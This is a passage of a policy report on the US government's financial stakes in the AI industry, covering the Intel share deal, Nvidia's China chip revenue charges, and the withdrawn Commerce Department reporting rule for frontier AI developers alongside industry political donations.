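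The pledge was probably not the only cause. Dozens of state legislatures or utility commissions had moved to adopt similar requirements by July, and Senate Democrats had their own reasons to demand protection for ratepayers in a bill that weakened environmental review. Congress might have passed something similar without the pledge. But the pledge made it easier for Republicans to support a new charge on a favored industry, because they could present it, as Evans did, as carrying out the president's policy.

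On electricity costs, the AI companies' access to Trump did not prevent a binding rule. It may have softened the early versions, since the pledge had no penalties and H.R. 9340 let states refuse, but the companies also accepted a cost that their customers and investors could easily bear. Promises about AI safety, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, lack the same public pressure because people don't see the risk on a monthly bill, as they do with electricity costs.

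That pressure may also be weaker at FERC, because few of the many voters who notice a higher electric bill will read a proposed rule on transmission pricing. The Data Center Coalition plans to take part in the rulemaking to "refine and improve upon" the act's data center provisions, and the utilities' trade group will also participate. Consumer advocates such as Maryland's have the expertise to respond and can quote the companies' well-documented promises. How FERC divides costs between data centers and other customers will affect household bills more than the pledge did.

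## Federal stakes, loans and chip revenue

The federal government has a financial interest in the AI supply chain, which it also regulates. It owns shares in the chipmaker Intel, lends to power companies that serve data centers, and has set a 25% charge on some of the chips that Nvidia sells to China.

### How Intel's grants became shares

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes chip factories in the United States. Intel won one of the largest awards, which the Commerce Department paid in installments as Intel met milestones. By August 2025, the department still owed Intel most of the money. On August 22, the department agreed to pay the remaining $8.9 billion, and Intel agreed to issue shares in return.

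Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's official notice to investors, splits the money into two parts. Intel issued 274.6 million shares, or one per $20.74, for about $5.7 billion in grants that the government would now pay early. The other $3.2 billion comes from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. Intel placed 158.7 million shares in escrow against that money and releases one for every $20 it receives. If some of the money never arrives, the government gets half of the leftover shares for free and Intel cancels the rest.

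Together these come to 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, at an average of $20.47 each, according to the announcement on Business Wire. That was below the market price. The government also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but it can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip manufacturing business within five years. This condition, the clearest in the deal, makes it expensive for Intel to sell off its factories.

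The department also agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the old grant agreement as met, as far as the law allowed, except those for Secure Enclave. Intel (2025) reported five days later that the two sides had signed an amendment to that agreement. Before the deal, officials could withhold an installment if Intel fell behind on a factory, but the government now owns the shares regardless of how slowly Intel builds.

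The government's Intel shares give it no board seat and no special right to information, according to GovCon Wire. It must vote as the board recommends, except on matters such as proposals that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. It could not sell any shares in the first year, and after that it can sell only through large public offerings.

The stake has done well as an investment so far. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, puts the value of the shares at about $61 billion at Intel's record close on June 22, 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. The government could not have sold at the peak because the one-year restriction still applied, but even the November value is 2.7 times what it paid. Taxpayers would have received no shares if the department had simply paid the grants. However, keeping the milestones might have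 given them more factories, which was the purpose of the grants.

### The pressure on Intel's board

On August 7, 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. Tan met him in the Oval Office four days later. In a call the same month, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's notes of the call, which became public through a shareholder lawsuit. According to a summary for the directors, they could refuse, but refusal would have consequences Shapiro could not predict.

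Intel's board minutes describe the proposed terms as not "attractive to the company," but the directors approved the deal two days later. Besides fear, they had a commercial reason to accept. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that the board materials suggested the administration could help Intel find customers. For a company struggling to fill its factories, this could have been worth more than the discount on the shares.

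Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reported an investor's suit in a Delaware state court in March, and Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists a federal case from April 10 that challenges the agency's decision. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. Shareholder Richard Paisner alleges that Intel's board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Intel had warned investors in 2025 that a court or Congress might later find the deal unauthorized.

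These documents show officials pressing a company while offering it favors. Most worries about political ties concern pressure in the other direction, but a company that accepts such an offer then has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials.

### Loans for reactors and power lines

In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The 835-megawatt reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and is not the one that partly melted down in 1979. Microsoft had agreed in September 2024 to buy the reactor's power for 20 years to match the electricity its data centers use.

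Constellation had announced the restart when it signed that contract, more than a year before the loan, so the loan probably lowered the cost of the restart but didn't determine whether it would happen. Microsoft's supplier gets lower borrowing costs, but Microsoft has not borrowed from the government. Taxpayers earn interest if Constellation repays on time, but they would share in any larger profit only if the government owned stock.

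A month earlier, the department had guaranteed $1.6 billion in loans to a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power, which planned to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. Data centers account for much of the demand growth the utility cited, but the lines also serve other customers, so it is hard to say how much federal lending is for AI.

Both deals used the Energy Department's existing loan program. In July 2025, Trump had also ordered the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for qualifying data center projects. Commerce does not appear to have announced a separate program for this.

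The government has a more direct interest in the power supply at Portsmouth, Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease most of a 10-gigawatt campus. In a 2025 trade deal, Japan promised to finance $550 billion of US projects that Trump would select, and in February 2026 the administration named a $33 billion gas plant at Portsmouth as one of the first. The two governments agreed to split the income from such projects equally until Japan recovers its money with interest, after which the United States takes 90%. The United States therefore stands to earn money from a power plant whose main customer may be a frontier AI company.

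### What the government gave Stargate

Stargate, OpenAI's best-known data center venture, began with much less help. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The partners, who also included the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, said they would invest $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion over four years.

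None of this was federal money. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get power, and he publicized the project at a White House event. Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had started in 2024, so the government did not cause that part of the project. The companies gave the new president a very large investment figure to announce. Elon Musk, then one of Trump's closest allies, publicly doubted that they had the money.

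The later campus at Portsmouth depends much more on the federal government, which chose the gas plant for Japanese financing and owns part of the proposed site. OpenAI's expansion therefore now receives more federal help than the January 2025 announcement alone would suggest.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over the long term, far more than its revenue could support. On November 5 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop," or guarantee, could help the company finance chips.

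A federal loan guarantee helps AI developers because their chips lose value quickly, which makes them poor collateral. Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion at 9% interest. If the government promises to repay the lenders after a default, they might accept 6%, which saves the developer $3 billion a year. The government pays nothing up front, but if demand for AI falls and the developer fails, taxpayers owe whatever the sale of the used chips doesn't cover.

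David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He argued the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Friar said the word "backstop" had muddied her point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

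Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. In a letter to the White House on October 27, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. The credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion campus if all the spending qualified. The letter also asked for grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. This is a large request for public money, though it does not include a guarantee of OpenAI's own debt.

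The administration does not appear to have given OpenAI such a guarantee since. Sacks's argument against one is sound if a single company fails through bad management. It is less convincing if investors abandon the whole industry at once, because the other developers would be in trouble too. The government would also have more of its own money at risk in that case, through its shares in a chipmaker and its loans to power companies, which would make it harder to keep a promise not to bail anyone out.

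### A cut of chip sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned Nvidia from selling Chinese customers the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export limits. Trump later said he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of the revenue in return for lifting the ban, and Huang countered with 15%. Nvidia received its licenses two days after they agreed, according to the Deccan Herald. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted the same percentage.

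In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. Huang told members of Congress under oath that this time Trump first asked for 50% of the sales, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%. Huang called the chance to sell in China "a big gift" and put the market at about $100 billion a year (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

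| Chips | Status for sale to China | Government's share | How it would collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 | Allowed again from August 2025 | 15% of revenue | Payment in return for export licenses |
| Nvidia H200 | Allowed for approved buyers from December 2025 | 25% | Tariff as the chips pass through the United States |
| Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin | Barred | None | Not applicable |

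The government has probably earned little from H200 sales to China. The Commerce Department licensed the sale of almost 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those chips would sell for $17.4 billion and bring the government about $4.4 billion. But Beijing first blocked the imports and then allowed only small numbers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

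In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had shipped to China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). These sales made up less than 1% of data center revenue in Nvidia's next quarterly report, and the company wrote off $400 million of unsold H200s, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

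On November 17, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop all H200 sales in China (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Huang had resigned days earlier but returned on November 23. He still speaks warmly of the Chinese market, so the decision may not last.

### The legal and security objections

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for an export license application. The 15% arrangement is hard to reconcile with either. A company that must pay to get a license is not paying voluntarily, though the arrangement's defenders can call the payment voluntary because no company has to sell chips to China.

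The H200 arrangement looks safer in court because the government collects the 25% as an import tariff, not an export tax, under a 1962 trade law on national security. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, which could go straight to China, but Nvidia sends them through the United States for inspection. However, a judge might question how chips that only pass through the country on their way to China threaten American industry. Huang described the payment differently, as a fee for inspecting the technology, which would bring back the problem with the 2018 law.

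It is also unclear who would sue. Nvidia and AMD have the strongest claim to harm, but they agreed to the terms and need the administration's goodwill for future licenses. Members of Congress who dislike the policy usually can't sue over it. An arrangement like this can therefore last for years without a judge deciding whether it is legal.

Critics in Congress object mostly on security grounds. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said in 2025 that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue. A payment does not make a chip less useful for training a dangerous model or designing weapons, so the decision to license the H200 should depend on whether it is safe to sell, regardless of the 25% payment.

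A charge could still make sense for sales that fall in between, with a modest risk and a real benefit, because it could discourage the less valuable ones and raise money for enforcement. Nvidia also argues that Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will support Chinese chipmakers instead. But a charge designed for this purpose would reflect an estimate of the risk. The two men seem to have haggled over the 25%, and nothing in Huang's account suggests that anyone calculated it.

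### The November 2026 rule and Congress

Chinese companies could sometimes use the chips without owning them, by renting them over the internet from data centers in other countries. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's export control agency released a rule to close this gap, which took effect on November 19.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Because of the risk of smuggling, exporters also now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule does not ban these sales outright, so its effect depends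 on how many licenses officials grant.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although the bureau normally writes its own. The Commerce Department, which had licensed the H200s, may have wanted to distance itself from the tougher policy, or the White House may have wanted someone else in charge of it.

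Congress may tighten controls on chip exports. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. His committee approved it in January 2026. In early December lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defense bill.

The questioning of Huang on December 1 added to the pressure. Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, complained that Huang could not recall basic facts and called for export control legislation before year-end. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) notes that Huang accepted the need for strong licensing rules and action against smuggling.

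A vote in Congress would be slower and clumsier than a Commerce Department license, but it would prevent a chief executive from settling the terms in a private conversation with the president.

### Does a government that profits regulate less?

The government has always had some interest in the industry's profits because it taxes them at 21%. The same interest in the profits of tobacco companies and banks has not stopped it from regulating them. The chip charge is different because it applies only to sales that the government is supposed to restrict for security reasons, so the government gives up potential revenue whenever it refuses a license.

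The money is probably too small to matter much, since even $4.4 billion would be less than a thousandth of annual federal revenue. But a president can get political credit from a deal that barely affects the budget. Trump often praises the rise in Intel's share price since the government bought in, and a president who measures success by a company's share price has a reason to avoid rules that would lower it.

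A stake in Nvidia would make this problem far larger. Trump said in December 2026 that he had considered having the government take one, and White House officials told the news site Semafor that he was serious. Nvidia's market value reached $5 trillion in late 2025. If the government owned 10% of the company at that valuation, an export rule that cut Nvidia's value by 4% would cost the government $20 billion on paper. Officials might still adopt the rule, but they would have to explain the loss.

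Trump and his family also have about ten financial ties to the company, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump överväger att staten köper andel i Nvidia, uppger Semafor* (2026), a summary by the Swedish news site Techkoll. These ties could influence his decisions about the company even if the government owned no shares in it.

The November rule is only weak evidence against the theory. The administration restricted the industry while it had a deal to profit from chip sales, but it earned no special share from chips in Malaysia or Singapore, so restricting those cost it almost nothing. The rule could even have increased Chinese demand for the H200, on which the government would collect 25%, though that is unlikely to be the motive, since closing an obvious loophole is reason enough. The continued ban on Blackwell chips is better evidence against the theory, because the administration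 is giving up potential revenue. Huang has said Nvidia would pay the same 25% on Blackwell if the government asked. If Trump approved those sales after negotiating a percentage, with no new finding on security, that would be strong evidence that the revenue had weakened the controls.

The administration's treatment of Huang shows that it can care a great deal about a company in which it owns no stake. He had resigned amid reports of a relationship with the head of a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Trump publicly asked for his return, and CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that officials spent a weekend on the plan and gave the company assurances. Trump said that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports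 that he also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export-control compliance. Nvidia's importance to the stock market and to American AI probably explains this concern better than any revenue from the H200.

Supporters of public ownership reply that it gives the government leverage and taxpayers a return. The Intel stake supports the claim about returns. If AI makes a few companies very rich while reducing the income of workers, who pay much of the country's taxes, it could make sense for the public to own shares in those companies. The government could also raise the money by taxing the whole industry, without choosing which companies to invest in or worrying about their share prices.

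The case that owning shares gives the government leverage is weaker. Officials put pressure on Intel before they owned any shares, using grants and the president's ability to help or hurt the company. The deal gave them no board seat or special information, and it released Intel from most of its grant obligations. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the government instead took a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad, but carries no right to profits. A similar share in a chipmaker or frontier developer could include a right to inspect security or require testing, and the government would lose no money if a safety rule lowered the stock price.

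The Intel stake also gives the Commerce Department a conflict of interest, because it both holds the shares and decides on export licenses for Intel's rivals, Nvidia and AMD. No evidence has emerged that it has denied a rival's license in order to help Intel. But a company that loses a license can now reasonably ask whether the department did it to protect its investment rather than the country. Moving the shares to an independent fund would help, but only if the president also stopped negotiating the deals himself.

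## The withdrawn reporting rule and donations to the president's super PAC

Officials sought shares and revenue for the government in the Intel and Nvidia deals. AI executives have also given money to the president's own political operation. In September 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Less than three months later, the Commerce Department withdrew a proposed rule that would have required OpenAI and other frontier developers to report regularly on their most powerful models.

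The Lever, an investigative news site, argued in September 2026 that donations like this one helped get the rule withdrawn. The timing looks bad, but Trump had promised to cancel the policy behind the rule almost two years before the Brockmans' gift, and he canceled that policy on his first day back in office.

### What developers would have had to report

The rule grew out of Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI safety, which he signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models," meaning general-purpose models that are, or could easily become, good at dangerous tasks such as hacking or designing biological weapons. In early 2024, the administration began to require safety test results from the largest developers (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That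 September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system under docket number BIS-2024-0047.

The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) contains the proposal. A company would have had to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations
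- acquire, build or possess a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on a network faster than 300 gigabits per second

An operation is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, so about 100,000 of them would reach the second threshold. Musk's xAI had just built a cluster of roughly that size in Memphis. At 40% of its maximum speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The hypothetical 300-megawatt campus could power about 200,000 H100s, so even an owner that only rented the chips to others would probably have had to report the cluster.

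Few companies operated on this scale. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 were above the thresholds, and described them all as well-resourced.

Each company would have notified the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent it questions, which it had 30 days to answer. Companies with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for a time, a requirement that appears in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a summary in a database of AI laws. The questions would have covered:

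- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were secured
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) lists model weights and test results among the required disclosures. The last category of disclosures was broad enough for the bureau to ask about risks not yet identified in 2024.

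However, the rule only required developers to report information. They did not have to pass any test, and the bureau could not delay a release. The bureau would generally have kept the answers confidential, so the public would have learned little from them directly.

### A Korean War law and the objections to using it

The legal basis for the reporting rule was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to supply the Korean War. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to use its powers under that law. One of those powers lets the government survey companies on whether American industry can meet the country's defense needs. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but prison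 would be a serious risk for its executives.

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued it needed the information to make sure the technology was safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks, and had limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or others. The military was likely to use these models, so officials had a fairly direct defense reason for asking about them.

Critics objected that Biden was stretching an emergency production law to regulate software. They had a point, since a chatbot's test results have little in common with a shipyard's production capacity. But the rule would only have collected information, which is what the law's survey power is for. An order under the same law restricting which models companies could release would have been much harder to defend.

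OpenAI and investors in AI companies also opposed the requirement, according to *Une réglementation sur l'IA était en passe d'être adoptée*, a French digest of The Lever's article. The wording of the comments would help show what OpenAI hoped to get from the next president, since a company that rejected federal reporting altogether would have wanted something very different from one that asked for a higher threshold and more than 30 days to answer.

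Some commenters wanted a stricter rule. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, asked for fuller quarterly reports on red-team tests, a confidential channel for workers to report dangers, and a registry of large collections of chips.

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the election. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

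### The donations, in order

The table lists the main donations alongside the history of the rule. An inaugural fund pays for the events around a president's swearing-in and can accept gifts of any size.

| Date | What happened to the policy | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's AI order | |
| July 2024 | Republican platform promises the same | |
| September 2024 | Commerce proposes the reporting rule | |
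| December 2024 | | Sam Altman announces $1 million for the inaugural fund |
| January 2025, a week before the inauguration | | Tools for Humanity gives $5 million to MAGA Inc. |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | |
| March 2025 | | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz give a combined $9 million to MAGA Inc. |
| June 2025 | | Elon Musk gives $5 million to MAGA Inc. |
| September 2025 | | Greg and Anna Brockman give $25 million to MAGA Inc. |
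| By December 2025 | Commerce withdraws the rule from the regulatory agenda | |

These gifts total $45 million, of which $39 million came after Trump revoked the order. The Lever took the super PAC figures from Federal Election Commission records. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the inaugural donation as Altman's largest direct political contribution. It also reports that he gave Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn the legal maximum of $3,300 each a month before the election. Altman cofounded Tools for Humanity, which scans people's eyes to verify that they are human and is behind a cryptocurrency.

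MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in six months. Field, in *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*, reports that the Brockmans' gift made up nearly a quarter of that total and equaled the largest in that filing. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that studies corporate influence, calls the couple the super PAC's largest donors of 2025.

Brockman has said that he and his wife started "getting involved politically" that year. He said their contributions support policies that advance American innovation and constructive dialogue between the government and the technology industry. He has also said his giving serves OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity. This explanation is compatible with either account of the donation. "Dialogue" with the government is a fairly good description of access, and a donor who sincerely thinks that reporting rules slow down useful technology may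 still want something in return for $25 million.

Donations made in 2026 came too late to cause the withdrawal, unless a donor had promised them earlier. They matter more for the later fights over AI rules. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million before the midterm elections to industry-affiliated super PACs and to "dark money" groups that do not disclose their donors. The Brockmans also gave to the industry's own super PAC, Leading the Future.

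### The Lever's case

Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Lever's Freddy Brewster. Brewster compared the timing of the donations with the rule's progress and described the result as "money in, regulations out." The rule was still formally under consideration while the donations grew, and Commerce withdrew it within three months of the largest donation. Brewster also wrote that documents showed a pressure campaign by "the same AI giants now claiming to have always welcomed federal regulation."

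The charge of inconsistency is a strong part of the case. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). This goes well beyond the 2024 rule. A company that opposed quarterly reports to the Commerce Department and now asks for an outside check before release either has changed its position or objected to something specific about the earlier rule, and it should explain the difference.

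The link between the money and the withdrawal is weaker, because Brewster's timeline mostly shows that one followed the other.

### Why the money probably did not buy the decision

Trump and the Republican Party promised to cancel Biden's AI order before Commerce proposed the reporting rule and before any of the donors in the table made the gifts listed there. Trump said at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel the order on his first day back in office. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation."

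Adding donations from 2024 to the table would weaken this point a little. Musk spent over $250 million to help Republicans in that year's election, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave millions. Their support might have made Trump more determined to keep his promise, but all three announced their support in July 2024, seven months after he made the promise in Iowa.

Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, mentions the revocation alongside Altman's $1 million donation and OpenAI's later work for government agencies. Altman did gain from his relationship with Trump, who announced the Stargate data center venture with him the next day. But the revocation is weak evidence of a favor to Altman, since Trump would almost certainly have signed it even if Altman had given nothing.

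Revoking Biden's order did not by itself end the reporting rule. The power to survey companies comes from the Defense Production Act, so Commerce could have finished the rule without the order. Someone in the new administration still had to decide not to finish it, and donations could have affected that decision, which makes this version of The Lever's argument harder to dismiss.

Even so, by then the department was very unlikely to complete the rule. It was one of the main requirements of Biden's order, and on January 23, 2025 Trump had told officials to review everything agencies had done under that order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy of removing barriers to AI. The rule stayed on the regulatory agenda, the government's list of rules that agencies are working on, but agencies often leave abandoned rules there for months. The withdrawal date may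 therefore show only when someone updated the list.

Internal documents could change this assessment. If Commerce staff were drafting a final version of the rule in August 2025 and a political appointee stopped them in October, the Brockmans' gift would look much worse. If the last draft dates from January 2025, the gift is irrelevant to the decision.

The donors also seem unlikely to have given money to influence this particular rule. Musk had publicly supported a 2024 California bill that would have imposed stricter safety duties on developers. He donated in June, weeks after a bitter public fight with Trump, and was more likely trying to repair that relationship. Andreessen and Horowitz had complaints about cryptocurrency and antitrust policy as well as AI, and Tools for Humanity also had an interest in cryptocurrency.

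The Brockmans' $25 million gift is the most suspicious of the five because OpenAI would certainly have had to report. But that money would have paid for a large compliance department for years, and the rule would not have restricted the company's products or delayed their release. If Brockman wanted something specific, it was more likely something like the data center tax credit that OpenAI requested a month after the gift, or relief from state AI laws.

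The rule would have required Anthropic and Google to report as well as OpenAI, so withdrawing it did not favor donors over their rivals. The withdrawal may have been a favor to the whole industry, but Trump might also have adopted the policy anyway.

### Access and agreement

The evidence better fits the explanation that Trump and several of the donors already agreed about Biden's AI policy, and that the donors then gained or kept unusually good access to him.

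Andreessen and Horowitz described both parts in July 2024, when they explained on their podcast why they supported Trump. AI policy was one of their complaints about Biden. Masnick, in *ai policy*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, argues that their most revealing complaint was about meetings. They had met Trump, but they said of Biden, "We have not met with President Biden. We attempted and failed." They had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, whose department would soon propose the reporting rule, so their complaint suggests how much they valued direct contact with the president.

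In May 2026, the White House invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to watch Trump sign an order creating a voluntary government review of up to 90 days for new frontier models. The White House called off the ceremony after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks intervened overnight, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. Fortune (2026) also reported that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off.

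These conversations are much better evidence of influence than the donations are, because a specific decision changed within hours. They also suggest that someone can get the president on the phone without a large gift to MAGA Inc., and running one of the world's largest companies is probably enough. Zuckerberg is not among the super PAC donors in the table, though Meta had given $1 million to the inaugural fund. OpenAI, whose president had given the super PAC $25 million, was one of the companies due to attend the canceled ceremony.

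The callers may have had honest reasons. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that 90 days is a significant delay in a fast-moving race and that the government might lack the staff to review every model. Officials could also use early access to favor some companies over others. But none of these objections applies to the 2024 rule, which let developers release models whenever they liked and answer the bureau's questions later.

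Shared belief does not explain everything either, because many of Trump's own voters wanted more oversight. Fortune reported that more than 60 of his prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters favored government testing before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its wording may have raised the figure, but wording alone is unlikely to have turned a minority into 79%. When Trump had to choose between these voters and the executives, the executives had the advantage of being able to call him directly.

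Still, if the donors wanted predictable, light regulation, they did not get it. Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews in early June 2026. His officials went much further and imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models before they had put the order into effect, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. One policy adviser who works with the large developers compared dealing with the White House to "walking on eggshells." Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes companies navigating personalities and politics because they had no clear rules.

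By late June, executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his case-by-case crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) had made a similar comparison in May. Unpredictable case-by-case decisions give executives a reason to donate even if they expect no favor.

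### What the government no longer learns

By withdrawing the rule, the government mainly gave up advance warning. Officials would have known about a very large training run or cluster up to six months in advance. They could have compared companies' plans every quarter and seen, for instance, that one developer was expanding its computing power much faster than it was improving its security. A company's public report on a finished model comes too late to give that warning, and it includes only what the company chooses to publish.

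Information about security would have been especially useful. Few companies publish the details of how they protect model weights, because thieves could use them. A confidential report to the government avoids this problem. Officials could have learned which laboratories needed help against foreign spies, or which had ignored an obvious weakness.

The government also lost the right to ask follow-up questions. By October 2026, officials and researchers had become more concerned about AI systems that help build their successors. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies tell the government how they use AI for this purpose. Under the 2024 rule, the bureau could probably have added that question to its next quarterly survey, but asking it now may require a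 new law or rule.

The reporting rule had limits. It relied on companies to report honestly and gave the bureau no inspectors to send into their data centers. A fixed training threshold would also have become less useful over time, because developers have found ways to make models more capable without using all the extra computing power in one training run. And officials who receive a frightening test result still need the legal power and the will to act on it.

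No federal requirement has replaced the rule. The June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary framework for the government to review certain advanced models. The benchmark for deciding which models it covers was due on August 1. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that the White House later called the framework complete without disclosing its contents or reviewers. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Trump "took millions from AI billionaires" and then set up a voluntary review "that no one has seen," according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

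Developers also agree to let the government test some of their models, and those tests may reveal more than a written report would. But a company can decline, and the Commerce Department center that runs the tests has become less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that talks to the president may therefore have a second way to influence what happens after a bad test result.

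Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has introduced another bill that would restore some of what the government lost. It would replace voluntary access with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties. But in September, Constantin (2026) observed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that every binding review proposed in Washington had become voluntary. Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about the latest plan too.

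States have filled part of the gap. California now requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers some of the same risks as the 2024 rule, but it doesn't give federal officials regular, confidential reports on how each company protects its model weights. It also gave developers a new reason to want a single national standard, which could replace both the state laws and the missing federal rule.

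## The order against state AI laws

When the Commerce Department withdrew its reporting rule, the states were left as the main source of binding rules on how frontier developers manage safety risks. The White House and several AI companies have been trying to override those rules since 2025. Congress could do so through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 in July 2025. In his executive order of December 11, 2025, Trump pursued much the same goal through lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money.

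### What California and New York require

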